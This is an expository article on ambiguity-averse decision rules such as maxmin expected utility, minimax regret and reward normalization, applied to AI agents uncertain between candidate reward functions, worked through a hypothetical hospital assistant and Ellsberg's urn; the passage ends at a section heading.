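# Ambiguity-averse decision rules for AI agents uncertain about their reward

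## Uncertain rewards, ambiguity and the Ellsberg choices

Ambiguity-averse decision rules are methods for choosing when the relevant probabilities are unknown or only partly known. They tend to select options whose prospects depend little on the missing probabilities. Economists and statisticians have developed such rules since the 1950s, chiefly to describe or advise people. The rules are also relevant to AI agents that learn their goals from people. Such an agent may end up with several versions of its goal, all consistent with everything people taught it, and no good basis for judging how probable each one is.

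Designers usually give an agent a goal through a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, or to each action it can take there. Higher numbers mark what the designers want more of. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation, and the policy's value under a reward function is the total reward expected from following it. Engineers can write a reward function for a board game by hand, but nobody knows how to write one for looking after a patient, so engineers have the agent infer it from demonstrations, ratings or comparisons between two behaviours.

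### Why several rewards fit the same lessons

That inference rarely yields a single answer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well. This can remain true however much data of the same kind the agent receives.

Many systems, including the robots in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), use a linear reward, which multiplies each measurable feature of a situation by a coefficient and adds up the results. Suppose two features, x and y, had equal values in every demonstration. Then ax + by = (a + b)x throughout the data, so the data can determine only the sum a + b. A reward that counts only x and a reward that counts only y give identical scores to everything the agent has seen, but different scores to any situation where x and y differ.

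In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward. Feedback that a demonstrated policy is optimal rules out every reward under which another policy has a higher value. Feedback that one course of events is no better than another rules out every reward that gives the first a higher total. The rewards that satisfy every constraint are the candidate rewards, and together they form what the paper calls the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward.

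Uncertainty about the reward sometimes does no harm. Doubling every number in a reward function changes no choice, so an agent need not know which of the two versions is right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application. The uncertainty causes trouble only when the candidate rewards have different optimal policies.

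Chatbots have a noisier form of the problem. Their developers commonly train a separate reward model on people's comparisons between answers, then tune the chatbot to score well on it. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, and the ten gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread is statistical noise that more data would reduce. Confounded features are harder to fix. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models pick up shortcuts, such as answer length or certain keywords, and that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from such alternatives.

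### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses the term *model splintering* for cases where the features or concepts behind a goal break down. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gave the example of an AI trained on pictures of faces, where every smiling face has the word "happy" written across it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". The AI then gains the ability to alter the text, and unsmiling faces labelled "happy" appear. The original pictures are consistent with a reward for either the expression or the word, and the word would be the correct target if the designers wanted a program that reads captions.

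Armstrong calls carrying an old concept across such a break *concept extrapolation*. Sometimes there is one obvious way to do this, as with a car in a new colour, which is still a car. But a concept can also be extended in several ways. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, led to both a quantity in physics and the study of how warmth feels.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried the idea on a simple platform game. In the training levels the coin always lay at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Standard agents learn to run right and ignore a coin that lies anywhere else. The team's agent explored new levels without reward information and distinguished the two candidate rewards.

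The count of two candidates depends on human judgement, though. Armstrong describes pictures in which one handwritten zero sits above another, or a one above a one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a program could sort the pictures just as well by any of hundreds of smaller strokes. Armstrong answers that further, unlabelled pictures show which features do not always occur together, and so which distinctions deserve attention. That helps, but the list of candidates still depends on judgement and on whatever new data the agent happens to meet, and no decision rule that works from such a list can guard against a reward missing from it.

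An agent with a list of candidates can ask people which one they meant, but they may be out of reach or have no settled view. When several extrapolations remain possible and nothing further will decide between them, Armstrong has suggested taking a "conservative mix" of them all. He defends this on the grounds that human values mostly show diminishing returns. Few people could state how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, yet hardly any of the answers they might give would lead to a world without art or a world without people. One method he mentions is to add the logarithms of the values, so that a very low score on any one candidate sharply reduces the total.

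Armstrong calls this combination "more a placeholder than a full method". His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that some candidates cannot be mixed. If one favours a high bank balance for ever, and another favours a high balance up to some date and a low one afterwards, the two are exact opposites after that date. Armstrong agreed that strictly opposed values do not combine, but replied that an agent should ignore a sudden reversal for which it has no evidence. That seems right for the bank balance, but it doesn't settle what "conservative" should mean in the ordinary case, where candidates partly conflict. Decision theory has several precise answers to that question.

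### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urn

Decision theorists describe a choice with three ingredients. A *state* of the world settles everything the chooser is uncertain about. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state, and a *constant act* gives the same outcome in all of them. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. Given a probability p(s) for each state s, the expected utility of an act f is the average

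EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all states. On the standard Bayesian account, which Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, sets out before surveying its rivals, a rational agent has one probability for every event and chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

*Risk* is uncertainty with known probabilities, as with a fair die. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty whose probabilities are unknown or only partly known. The term comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, whose paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) tied it to the amount, type and reliability of someone's information and to how far its sources agree. He added that ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful. A learned reward can be ambiguous in this way. For example, another hundred thousand demonstrations in which x equals y would not show which of the two the reward depends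 on.

Whether the uncertainty is risk or ambiguity affects which remedy fits. Banerjee and colleagues simulate a choice among three options whose estimated rewards are noisy. Optimizing on the estimates alone did worse than picking at random in 39% of the runs, and taking the size of the noise into account cut that to 0.15%. Their model covers only risk, however, because it assumes errors that are independent, bell-shaped and centred on the truth, with a known spread. Ten reward models trained on the captioned faces might all rely on the caption, and their agreement would then not show whether the caption was what the reward was meant to track. Lazzati and Metelli assume only that the true reward lies somewhere in the feasible set, with no probability distribution over it, so they guard against the worst case.

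Ellsberg's best-known example shows that the difference can matter to choice. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow, in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. The bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red (30) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

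Most people prefer I to II, and also IV to III. Assume only that $100 is better than nothing. No single set of probabilities then fits both choices:

- I over II requires p(red) > p(black).
- IV over III requires p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow), and so p(black) > p(red).

A dislike of risk cannot explain the pattern either, since each bet has only two possible payoffs and the contradiction arises whatever their utilities. The choices violate an axiom that the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome should not affect the preference between them. Bets I and II pay the same amount on yellow, and so do bets III and IV. The two pairs differ only in that shared payoff, which is $0 in the first pair and $100 in the second, yet this change reverses the usual preference.

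Ellsberg collected his answers by asking colleagues, many of them eminent theorists, about hypothetical bets and giving them time to reconsider. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, and Savage also violated them when Ellsberg last tested him. A smaller group had the reverse pattern, II over I and III over IV, which doesn't fit any single probability either. Hill reports that later experiments confirm the general tendency to prefer known odds, but that people tend to bet on the urn of unknown composition when there are ten colours instead of two. Whether these choices are rational remains in dispute.

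The usual choices do fit a simple rule, which is to rank the bets by their lowest possible chance of winning. The probability of black can lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so this lowest chance is 1/3 for bet I, 0 for II, 1/3 for III and 2/3 for IV, which puts I above II and IV above III. The rule takes the worst case over probabilities, not payoffs. Each bet can pay either $0 or $100, so ranking them by worst payoff alone would leave all four tied.

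Most of the theory since then uses a setting that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, where an act leads in each state to a lottery with known probabilities instead of a definite outcome. They compared the uncertainty about the state to a horse race, whose odds are a matter of opinion, and the lottery to a roulette wheel, whose odds are known. This setting makes it possible to mix acts. A half-and-half *mixture* of f and g gives, in every state, an even chance of what f yields there and what g yields there. Bets on black and on yellow are each ambiguous, but mixing them this way gives a known chance of winning, ½ · p(black) + ½ · p(yellow) = ½ · 2/3 = 1/3, whatever the urn contains.

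### A hospital assistant with two candidate rewards

One small example will serve for all the rules. Imagine an AI assistant that plans the care of hospital patients. In its training cases, the patients who reported feeling comfortable were also the ones who recovered well, so two candidates fit everything it learned: R1 rewards reported comfort and R2 rewards clinical recovery. On a new ward the two come apart. The assistant can follow policy A, which relies on heavy sedation, policy B, which gets patients up and exercising early, or policy C, a moderate course between them. The numbers are invented:

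| Policy | Value under R1 (comfort) | Value under R2 (recovery) | Average with equal weights | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

*Weights* are probabilities assigned to the candidate rewards. With equal weights the assistant chooses A, which has an expected value of 5, against 4 for both B and C. But nothing in the training cases supports equal weights over any others. If the assistant regards every weighting as admissible, the expected values of A and B can each fall as low as 0, while C, a constant act, stays at 4. Maximizing the worst-case expected value therefore selects C. Armstrong's sum of logarithms also selects C, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. C yields 6 points less than A if comfort was the goal, and 4 less than B if recovery was. The comparison also makes the large assumption that a point of comfort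 is worth exactly a point of recovery.

An assistant that chooses C cannot be maximizing expected value, whatever weight w it puts on R1. The expected values are 10w for A, 8(1 − w) for B and 4 for C, so C beats A only if w is below 0.4 and beats B only if w is above 0.5. Likewise, the usual choices from Ellsberg's urn do not maximize expected value under any single set of probabilities.

Economists have proposed a few families of rules, which differ in how they use the *weight set* (the weightings the agent regards as admissible) or in what they replace it with. Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, evaluates each policy under the admissible weighting least favourable to it. Alpha-maxmin blends that worst case with the best case in a fixed proportion. Smooth ambiguity averages over the candidates, but counts a bad result under one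 more heavily than an equally large good result under another. Variational preferences use the worst case over all weightings while penalizing implausible ones. Multiplier preferences are the version that measures implausibility by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Theories of incomplete preference leave some pairs of policies unranked. One of them keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every admissible weighting. Another, E-admissibility, permits any policy that is best under at least one admissible weighting, which rules out C.

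## Treating candidate rewards as states, and the problem of common scales

The theorems behind most of these rules describe someone with a single utility function and many possible probabilities. A person betting on Ellsberg's urn knows what $100 is worth but not how many of the balls are black. The hospital assistant has the opposite problem. It may predict perfectly what sedation will do to a patient and still be uncertain whether the goal is comfort or recovery. To apply the rules to this case, engineers can treat the true reward as an unknown fact about the world or work directly with a set of utility functions. Either way, they have to decide how a point of R1 compares with a point of R2.

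### The true reward as an unknown fact

On the first translation, the states of the world are "R1 is the true reward" and "R2 is the true reward", the weights are the probabilities of those states, and each policy is an act. Philosophers writing on moral uncertainty already treat ethical theories this way. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord let a decision-maker hold degrees of belief in moral claims as well as factual ones. They start from the proposal that the decision-maker should choose the option with the highest average "choice-worthiness" across the theories.

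In Anscombe and Aumann's setting, however, an outcome has the same utility in every state, and uncertain rewards break that assumption. Policy A sedates the same patients to the same effect whichever reward is true. In physical terms, every policy is a constant act, and the states differ only in how good its outcome is. Utility therefore has to depend on the state, as with heavy sedation, which is worth 10 if R1 is true and 0 if R2 is. In terms of utility, Policy C is a constant act only because it happens to have the same value under both rewards.

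State-dependent utility also makes weights and units hard to tell apart. Equal weights with every R2 value tripled produce the same ranking of policies as weights of 1/4 and 3/4 with the original values. An observer could not tell from the assistant's choices whether it thought R2 was probable or thought a great deal was at stake if R2 was true. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) contains a similar result about rewards learned from several experts' comparisons: an expert's reliability and the size of a reward difference affect the data only through their product.

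An engineer could avoid state-dependent utility by redefining outcomes as amounts of reward, so that "4 points of whichever reward is true" is a single outcome. The theorems then apply unchanged. But this assumes that 4 points are equally good under either reward, which is what was in doubt.

### A set of utility functions

The second translation leaves the states alone and multiplies the utilities. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for someone to rank lotteries by their lowest expected utility over a set U of utility functions:

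V(p) = min over u in U of E_p[u].

Maccheroni interprets the rule as that of a conservative person who is unsure how good the outcomes are, considers many evaluations of them and acts on the worst. If U is the set of candidate rewards and each policy is a lottery over what may happen on the ward, the rule ranks each policy by its lowest expected reward under any candidate.

The theorem starts from a complete ranking of lotteries, though, and derives the utility functions from it, including their zero points and units. An engineer starts from the candidate rewards and wants a ranking, so the engineer has to get the scales from somewhere else. One of Maccheroni's axioms is that two lotteries should keep their order when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the best possible outcome. That holds if every utility function gives the best outcome the same number, because the mixing then adds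 an equal amount to each evaluation. But comfort and recovery may not have the same best outcome.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, take the worst case over a different quantity. The *certainty equivalent* of a lottery is the sure amount of money that someone would find exactly as good. For a utility function v it is c(p, v) = v⁻¹(E_p[v]), and the cautious person values a lottery at the lowest certainty equivalent in the set:

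V(p) = inf over v in U of c(p, v).

A cautious person who thinks an even chance of $0 or $10,000 could plausibly be worth anywhere from $3,500 to $4,500 will pay at most $3,500 for it. A sure $3,000 is worth $3,000 under every utility function, so caution never lowers the value of a sure amount.

The rule accounts for a well-known departure from expected utility. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No single utility function fits both choices, because the second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter. Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors give an example in which two functions are enough. The lowest certainty equivalent of the 80% gamble is $2,904, which is below $3,000. In the second pair, the lowest certainty equivalents are about $535 for the chance of $4,000 and $530 for the chance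 of $3,000. Their central axiom, negative certainty independence, allows a sure outcome to lose appeal when mixed with another lottery but never to gain it. They also show that the same rule results when someone with incomplete preferences chooses the sure outcome whenever they are unsure how it compares with a lottery.

Certainty equivalents are useful for uncertain rewards because they are in dollars, so adding a constant to v or doubling it doesn't change c(p, v). But every function in the set must increase with money, which means they all agree about which sure outcome is better and differ only over risk. R1 and R2 don't meet this requirement because they disagree about sure outcomes.

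### What each rule compares across candidates

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates the standard result that if V represents someone's preferences over lotteries by expected utility, then so does aV + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Each candidate reward therefore has its own arbitrary zero point, set by b, and arbitrary unit, set by a.

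Adding 5 to R2 for every policy changes no preference within R2. It gives A the values (10, 5), B (0, 13) and C (4, 9). The minimums are now 5, 0 and 4, so the worst-case choice moves from C to A. The table shows how the change affects other rules, including minimax regret, which picks the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available policy across the candidate rewards.

| Rule | Original values | R2 plus 5 | R2 times 3 |
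|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin over all weights | C | A | C |
| Sum of logarithms | C | A | C |
| Minimax regret | C | C | B |
| Average with equal weights | A | A | B |
| E-admissibility, all positive weights | A or B | A or B | A or B |

Regret and averages depend only on differences within each candidate, so they need common units but no common zero. The sum of logarithms needs a meaningful zero for each candidate but not common units, because tripling R2 adds the same log 3 to every policy's score. Maxmin needs common units and a common zero. Tripling R2 happens not to change its choice in the table, but adding 5 to R2 and then halving it makes the minimums 2.5, 0 and 4, so maxmin chooses C again.

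E-admissibility avoids this problem because any change of unit is equivalent to a change of weights, and it already allows every positive weight. The drawback is that both A and B remain admissible, so the assistant still has to choose between them. The problem returns if the range of weights is narrowed. With a weight between 50% and 60% on R1, only A is admissible on the original values, and only B is admissible once R2 is tripled.

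A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Pitis uses, does not supply the missing scale either. If each objective and the overall ranking satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and options that every objective ranks equally are also ranked equally overall, then overall value must be a constant plus a weighted sum of the separate values. The theorem guarantees that such weights exist but does not determine their size. It also does not apply to an agent that follows maxmin, because such an agent violates the axioms.

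### How much of the scale the data settle

Adding 5 to R2 might look like a trick. In fact, demonstrations leave exactly this open. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey what economists and computer scientists know about recovering rewards from behaviour. Take any reward r(s, a) for doing a in situation s, and any function h of situations. The reward

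r(s, a) + β · E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next situation and β discounts the future, leads to the same behaviour as r. This is called potential shaping. Each h(s′) that enters at one step drops out at the next, so over a whole course of events only the first term, −h(s₀), survives. If h is −5 in the starting situation, every policy's value rises by 5.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that demonstrations, however rich, do not determine the shaping terms. Economists often get a unique answer by assuming that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each situation. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous" because a wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. They also cite a proof that watching the same person in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identifies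 the reward up to a constant. This removes most of the shaping terms, but maxmin is sensitive to the constant that remains.

Comparisons between answers also leave parts of the reward undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) covers models that give each answer an average score and a spread. Its first proposition is that comparisons alone fix neither the zero point nor the unit of the scores. Both are fixed if people also judge whether an answer meets each of two fixed thresholds, called anchors. When people compare options by several hidden objectives at once, even the list of objectives is uncertain. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), comparisons can recover two objectives up to their order, but with three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the comparisons equally well.

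### Baselines and normalizations

The simplest solution to the zero-point problem is to measure every candidate reward from a shared baseline. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) encountered the problem in *Inverse Reward Design* while building a robot that plans for the worst case over many possible rewards. If one action has value zero under all of them, the robot will take it unless another action is better under every one, so they concluded that rewards need a reference point.

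In the hospital example, whichever policy is used as the baseline has the best minimum score, so choosing the baseline amounts to choosing the default. Measured from C, for instance, policies A, B and C score (6, −4), (−4, 4) and (0, 0), so C wins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the robot's initial state, its average behaviour in training, and a measure of the total reward available. Average training behaviour worked best, which they put down to the similarity between their training and test maps, and they expected the right choice to vary with the situation. Using the initial state makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is, which is sensible near lava but less so when a patient needs treatment.

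*Range normalization* sets the zero and unit of each candidate reward by giving its worst policy 0 and its best 1. C then scores (0.4, 0.5) and still wins under maxmin, and adding 5 to R2 no longer affects the result. But policies that nobody would choose now do. Suppose a policy D, worth 0 under R1 and −8 under R2, becomes available. The minimum scores become 0.5 for A, 0 for B, 0.4 for C and 0 for D, so adding D changes the choice from C to A.

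Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors object to range normalization on other grounds. They imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Range normalization makes one lie as bad on the first theory as the ten billion lives of agony are on the second, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family. They tentatively favour *variance normalization*, which gives every theory the same spread around its average, because they think it best gives equally credible theories an "equal say". They acknowledge the objection that one cannot be unfair to a theory, and that a theory that implies low stakes should perhaps have small numbers.

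Variance depends on how one counts the options. With equal weights, variance normalization narrowly favours B over A, because A leads by 2.43 standard deviations under R1 and B leads by 2.45 under R2. Listing B twice changes these leads to 2.44 and 2.41, so A wins. Armstrong raises this objection in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* and adds that variance also changes with distinctions every theory treats as irrelevant, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. Neither problem affects range normalization.

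Normalizing afresh for each decision can also lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors instead normalize once, over all the options the agent might ever face, which requires a prior probability for each set of options. Even so, Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalization can recommend a series of choices with less expected value than the opposite choices on every theory the person finds at all credible.

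### Common outcomes and agreed cases

Another repair, suggested by cautious expected utility, is to compare each policy with a gamble between two outcomes that all candidates rank the same way. Let G be a good outcome and Z a bad one under both rewards. A policy's score under each reward is the probability of G, with Z otherwise, that would make the gamble as good as the policy. If G is worth 10 and Z is worth 0 under both, A scores (1, 0), B (0, 0.8) and C (0.4, 0.4), and C wins on maxmin. These scores don't depend on the arbitrary constant and unit of each reward, but the winner can depend on the choice of Z. If Z is an illness that worsens painlessly, worth 0 under R1 and −10 under R2, the scores are (1, 0.5), (0, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.7), and A wins. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a financial version, in which a dollar is worth the same under every theory, and admitted that it could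 go badly wrong for theories under which dollars matter little.

Physical units can sometimes provide the common scale. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a driver who is late and drives at 100 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Under one candidate reward the driver always speeds, and under the other only when late. Predicting 75 km/h for a day when the driver is on time minimizes the worst-case error, although neither candidate implies that speed. This method doesn't use the rewards' own scales, but it assumes that guessing 25 km/h too high is as bad as guessing 25 km/h too low.

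In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) consider two learned rewards that conflict. They want a distribution over rewards that makes the behaviours recommended by the two about equally likely. The best policy under a reward doesn't depend on its zero or unit, so this approach needs no common scale. But it ignores how much would be lost if one of the behaviours were wrong.

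For learned rewards, the best-justified unit probably comes from the training cases. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people choose somewhat at random but are more likely to pick better actions. We can then infer the difference in value between two actions, relative to the size of the randomness, from how often a person picks one over the other. Candidates that fit the same choices, with the same assumed randomness, must assign the same differences. So R1 and R2 would have a common unit wherever comfort and recovery went together.

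Extending that unit to a new ward is still risky. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors give an example with two theories of population ethics, one that values average wellbeing and one that values the total. If the two are scaled to have equal stakes in a world of one person, the total view determines almost every real choice, even for someone who thinks it improbable. If they are scaled to have equal stakes in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view does. Similarly, with a unit fixed on mildly ill patients, nearly every choice about the severely ill could depend on whichever reward varies more among them.

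## Maxmin expected utility and its axioms

Suppose the hospital's designers have settled on a common scale, so that a point of comfort and a point of recovery are worth the same. Maxmin expected utility then gives each policy a worst-case score and chooses the policy with the highest. If w is the weight on R1, W is the weight set, and V₁ and V₂ are a policy's values under R1 and R2, its score is

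min over w in W of [w · V₁ + (1 − w) · V₂].

Suppose W contains the weights from 0.3 to 0.6. Policy A has an expected value of 10w, with a minimum of 3. Policy B has an expected value of 8(1 − w), with a minimum of 3.2. Policy C always has a value of 4, so the assistant chooses C. C is not the best policy under any single weighting, but the rule can select it because it evaluates A at 0.3 and B at 0.6. The assistant chooses C whenever W includes one weight below 0.4 and another above 0.5.

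Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; journal version 1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from another of Ellsberg's examples. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about the second urn to form one probability, so they consider a set of possible probabilities and judge each bet by its minimum expected utility across that set. The statistician Abraham Wald had already recommended a worst-case rule in 1950 for problems where no prior probabilities exist or the experimenter doesn't know them. Gilboa and Schmeidler added a list of conditions that a person's preferences meet exactly when the person follows their rule.

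### The six axioms

The notation f ≽ g means that the agent finds f at least as good as g, f ≻ g means that it strictly prefers f, and f ∼ g means that it is indifferent. The mixture αf + (1 − α)g yields f with probability α and g otherwise. As before, the assistant's policies are the acts and its candidate rewards are the states, so C is a constant act.

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Weak order | For any f and g, f ≽ g or g ≽ f. If f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h. |
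| Continuity | If f ≻ g ≻ h, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h for some α and β strictly between 0 and 1. |
| Monotonicity | If f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s, then f ≽ g. |
| Non-degeneracy | f ≻ g for at least one pair of acts. |
| Certainty independence | For any constant act h and any α strictly between 0 and 1, f ≻ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h. |
| Uncertainty aversion | If f ∼ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f for any α strictly between 0 and 1. |

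*Weak order* requires the assistant's preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means it can compare every pair of policies, including pairs on which its candidate rewards disagree. This is a strong requirement for an agent that doesn't know its own goal, and theories of incomplete preference drop it.

*Continuity* rules out infinitely bad outcomes. Let f be a comfortable recovery, g a slightly less comfortable one, and h the patient's death. The assistant must then accept some chance of death, perhaps a tiny one, for the extra comfort. Designers who want an absolute ban on an outcome have to impose it separately, for example by removing policies from the assistant's options.

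*Monotonicity* requires that if one policy is at least as good as another under every candidate, it is at least as good overall. That is hard to reject, but the axiom also assumes that an outcome is equally good in every state. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000), in *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, note that their version of the axiom implicitly rules out state-dependent preferences. The assistant's outcomes must therefore be amounts of reward, not physical events such as heavy sedation.

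*Non-degeneracy* only excludes an agent that is indifferent between all policies.

Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced *certainty independence*. Mixing A half-and-half with C turns its values from (10, 0) into (7, 2), which halves the gap between the candidate rewards and adds the same 2 points under each. The axiom requires the assistant's ranking to stay the same when every policy is changed in this way. So if it prefers C to A, it must still do so when every value is a hundred times as large, or when every policy brings 50 extra points whichever reward is true. This rules out more caution when the stakes are higher, which a designer might want. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) gives a reason to doubt the axiom: a mixture that consists almost entirely of a constant act carries almost no ambiguity, so preferences between such mixtures may differ from preferences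 between the original acts. Weakening the axiom gives variational preferences.

*Uncertainty aversion* requires that if the assistant is indifferent between two policies, it finds a lottery between them at least as good as either. Only this axiom makes the agent cautious, because an agent that judged every policy by its most favourable weighting would satisfy the other five.

### Where independence fails

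Expected utility requires more than certainty independence. Its independence axiom allows h to be any act, constant or not. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging, and the hospital example bears them out. With W from 0.3 to 0.6, the scores are as follows:

| Option | Value under R1 | Value under R2 | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ½A + ½B | 5 | 4 | 4.3 |
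| ½C + ½B | 2 | 6 | 3.6 |
| ½A + ½C | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |

The assistant prefers C to A, but when each is mixed with B, it prefers the mixture containing A, by 4.3 to 3.6. Full independence forbids this reversal. The reversal occurs because A does badly under R2 and B does badly under R1, so mixing them offsets both weaknesses. C scores the same under both rewards, so mixing in B only makes the result depend on which reward is true. Mixing with C causes no reversal, since ½A + ½C scores 3.5 and C mixed with itself still scores 4.

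Someone could object that the mixture is not a hedge at all, because once the coin lands, the assistant carries out either A or B and is as exposed as before. The strength of this objection depends on whether the uncertainty about the reward comes before or after the toss.

### The representation theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy all the axioms except perhaps non-degeneracy if and only if there are a utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set W of probability distributions over the states such that

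f ≽ g exactly when min over P in W of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in W of E_P[u(g)].

The function u is unique up to the choice of zero point and unit. If non-degeneracy also holds, W is unique. Without it, u is constant, so the agent is indifferent between all options whichever set is used as W.

A *convex* set contains every average of its members. Requiring convexity does not change the choices the rule makes, because the expected value under an average of two weightings lies between the expected values under the two. An assistant that admits only the weights 0.3 and 0.6 makes the same choices as one that also admits every weight in between.

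The proof first derives u from the ordinary expected-utility theorem for lotteries, which applies because certainty independence is the same as full independence among constant acts. Continuity and monotonicity then imply that every act has an equally good constant act, which for A is a sure 3. Let a be the list of an act's utilities in the different states, and let I(a) be the utility of the equally good constant act. Monotonicity ensures that two acts with the same list have the same value of I. The rest of the proof determines what kind of function I is.

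Certainty independence makes it respond simply to scaling. Let g have the list b, let y be a constant act as good as g, and let z be a constant act with utility 0. Since g ∼ y, the axiom implies αg + (1 − α)z ∼ αy + (1 − α)z. The first mixture has the list αb, and the second is worth αI(b) for sure, so

I(αb) = αI(b).

In the same way, mixing with a constant act whose utility isn't 0 shows that adding c to every entry of a list adds c to its score: I(a + c) = I(a) + c.

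Uncertainty aversion makes I concave, which means that the score of an average is at least the average of the scores. If I(a) = I(b), the axiom gives this directly. If I(a) is larger by some amount d, add d to every entry of b. The two lists now have equal scores, so the axiom applies, and the average of the lists has gained exactly d/2. Subtracting d/2 from both sides leaves

I(½a + ½b) ≥ ½I(a) + ½I(b).

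The last step turns a concave function of this kind into a minimum. With two candidates it is easy to picture. Plot each policy as a point, with its value under R1 on one axis and its value under R2 on the other. Because I is concave, the points that score 3 or more form a convex region. A lies on the boundary of that region at (10, 0), and so does a sure 3, at (3, 3). By certainty independence, every mixture of the two also scores exactly 3, so the boundary between them is a straight line:

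0.3 · V₁ + 0.7 · V₂ = 3.

The whole region lies on one side of this line. Monotonicity prevents the coefficients from being negative, and the point (3, 3) forces them to add up to 1, so they are a weighting. This weighting gives A an expected value equal to A's score, and gives every other policy an expected value at least as high as that policy's own score. Repeating this for every policy produces a collection of weightings. For each policy, one weighting in the collection gives an expected value equal to the policy's score and none gives a lower one, so the score is the policy's minimum expected value over the collection. With more states, Gilboa and Schmeidler replace the line with a general theorem about separating convex sets.

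The set of weights is unique because any two different sets lead to different preferences between some pair of options. For example, an assistant whose weights ran from 0.2 to 0.6 would score A at 2 instead of 3, so it would prefer a sure 2.5 to A, while the original assistant would prefer A.

The proof relies heavily on lotteries, which some decision theorists would rather not assume. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues prove the same result for Savage's kind of act, which yields a definite amount of money in each state. In place of mixtures they use a *standard sequence*, a series of amounts equally spaced in utility. To build one, they choose an event and two payments, then find how much extra money, paid if the event doesn't happen, exactly makes up for receiving the smaller payment if it does. Repeating this from the new amount gives the next one. An amount midway between two others in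 the sequence can then replace a half-and-half lottery over them. In this version, hedging means choosing an act whose results vary less between states, as C does, and requires no coin toss. The theorem holds even with only two states.

### How little ambiguity the Ellsberg choices need

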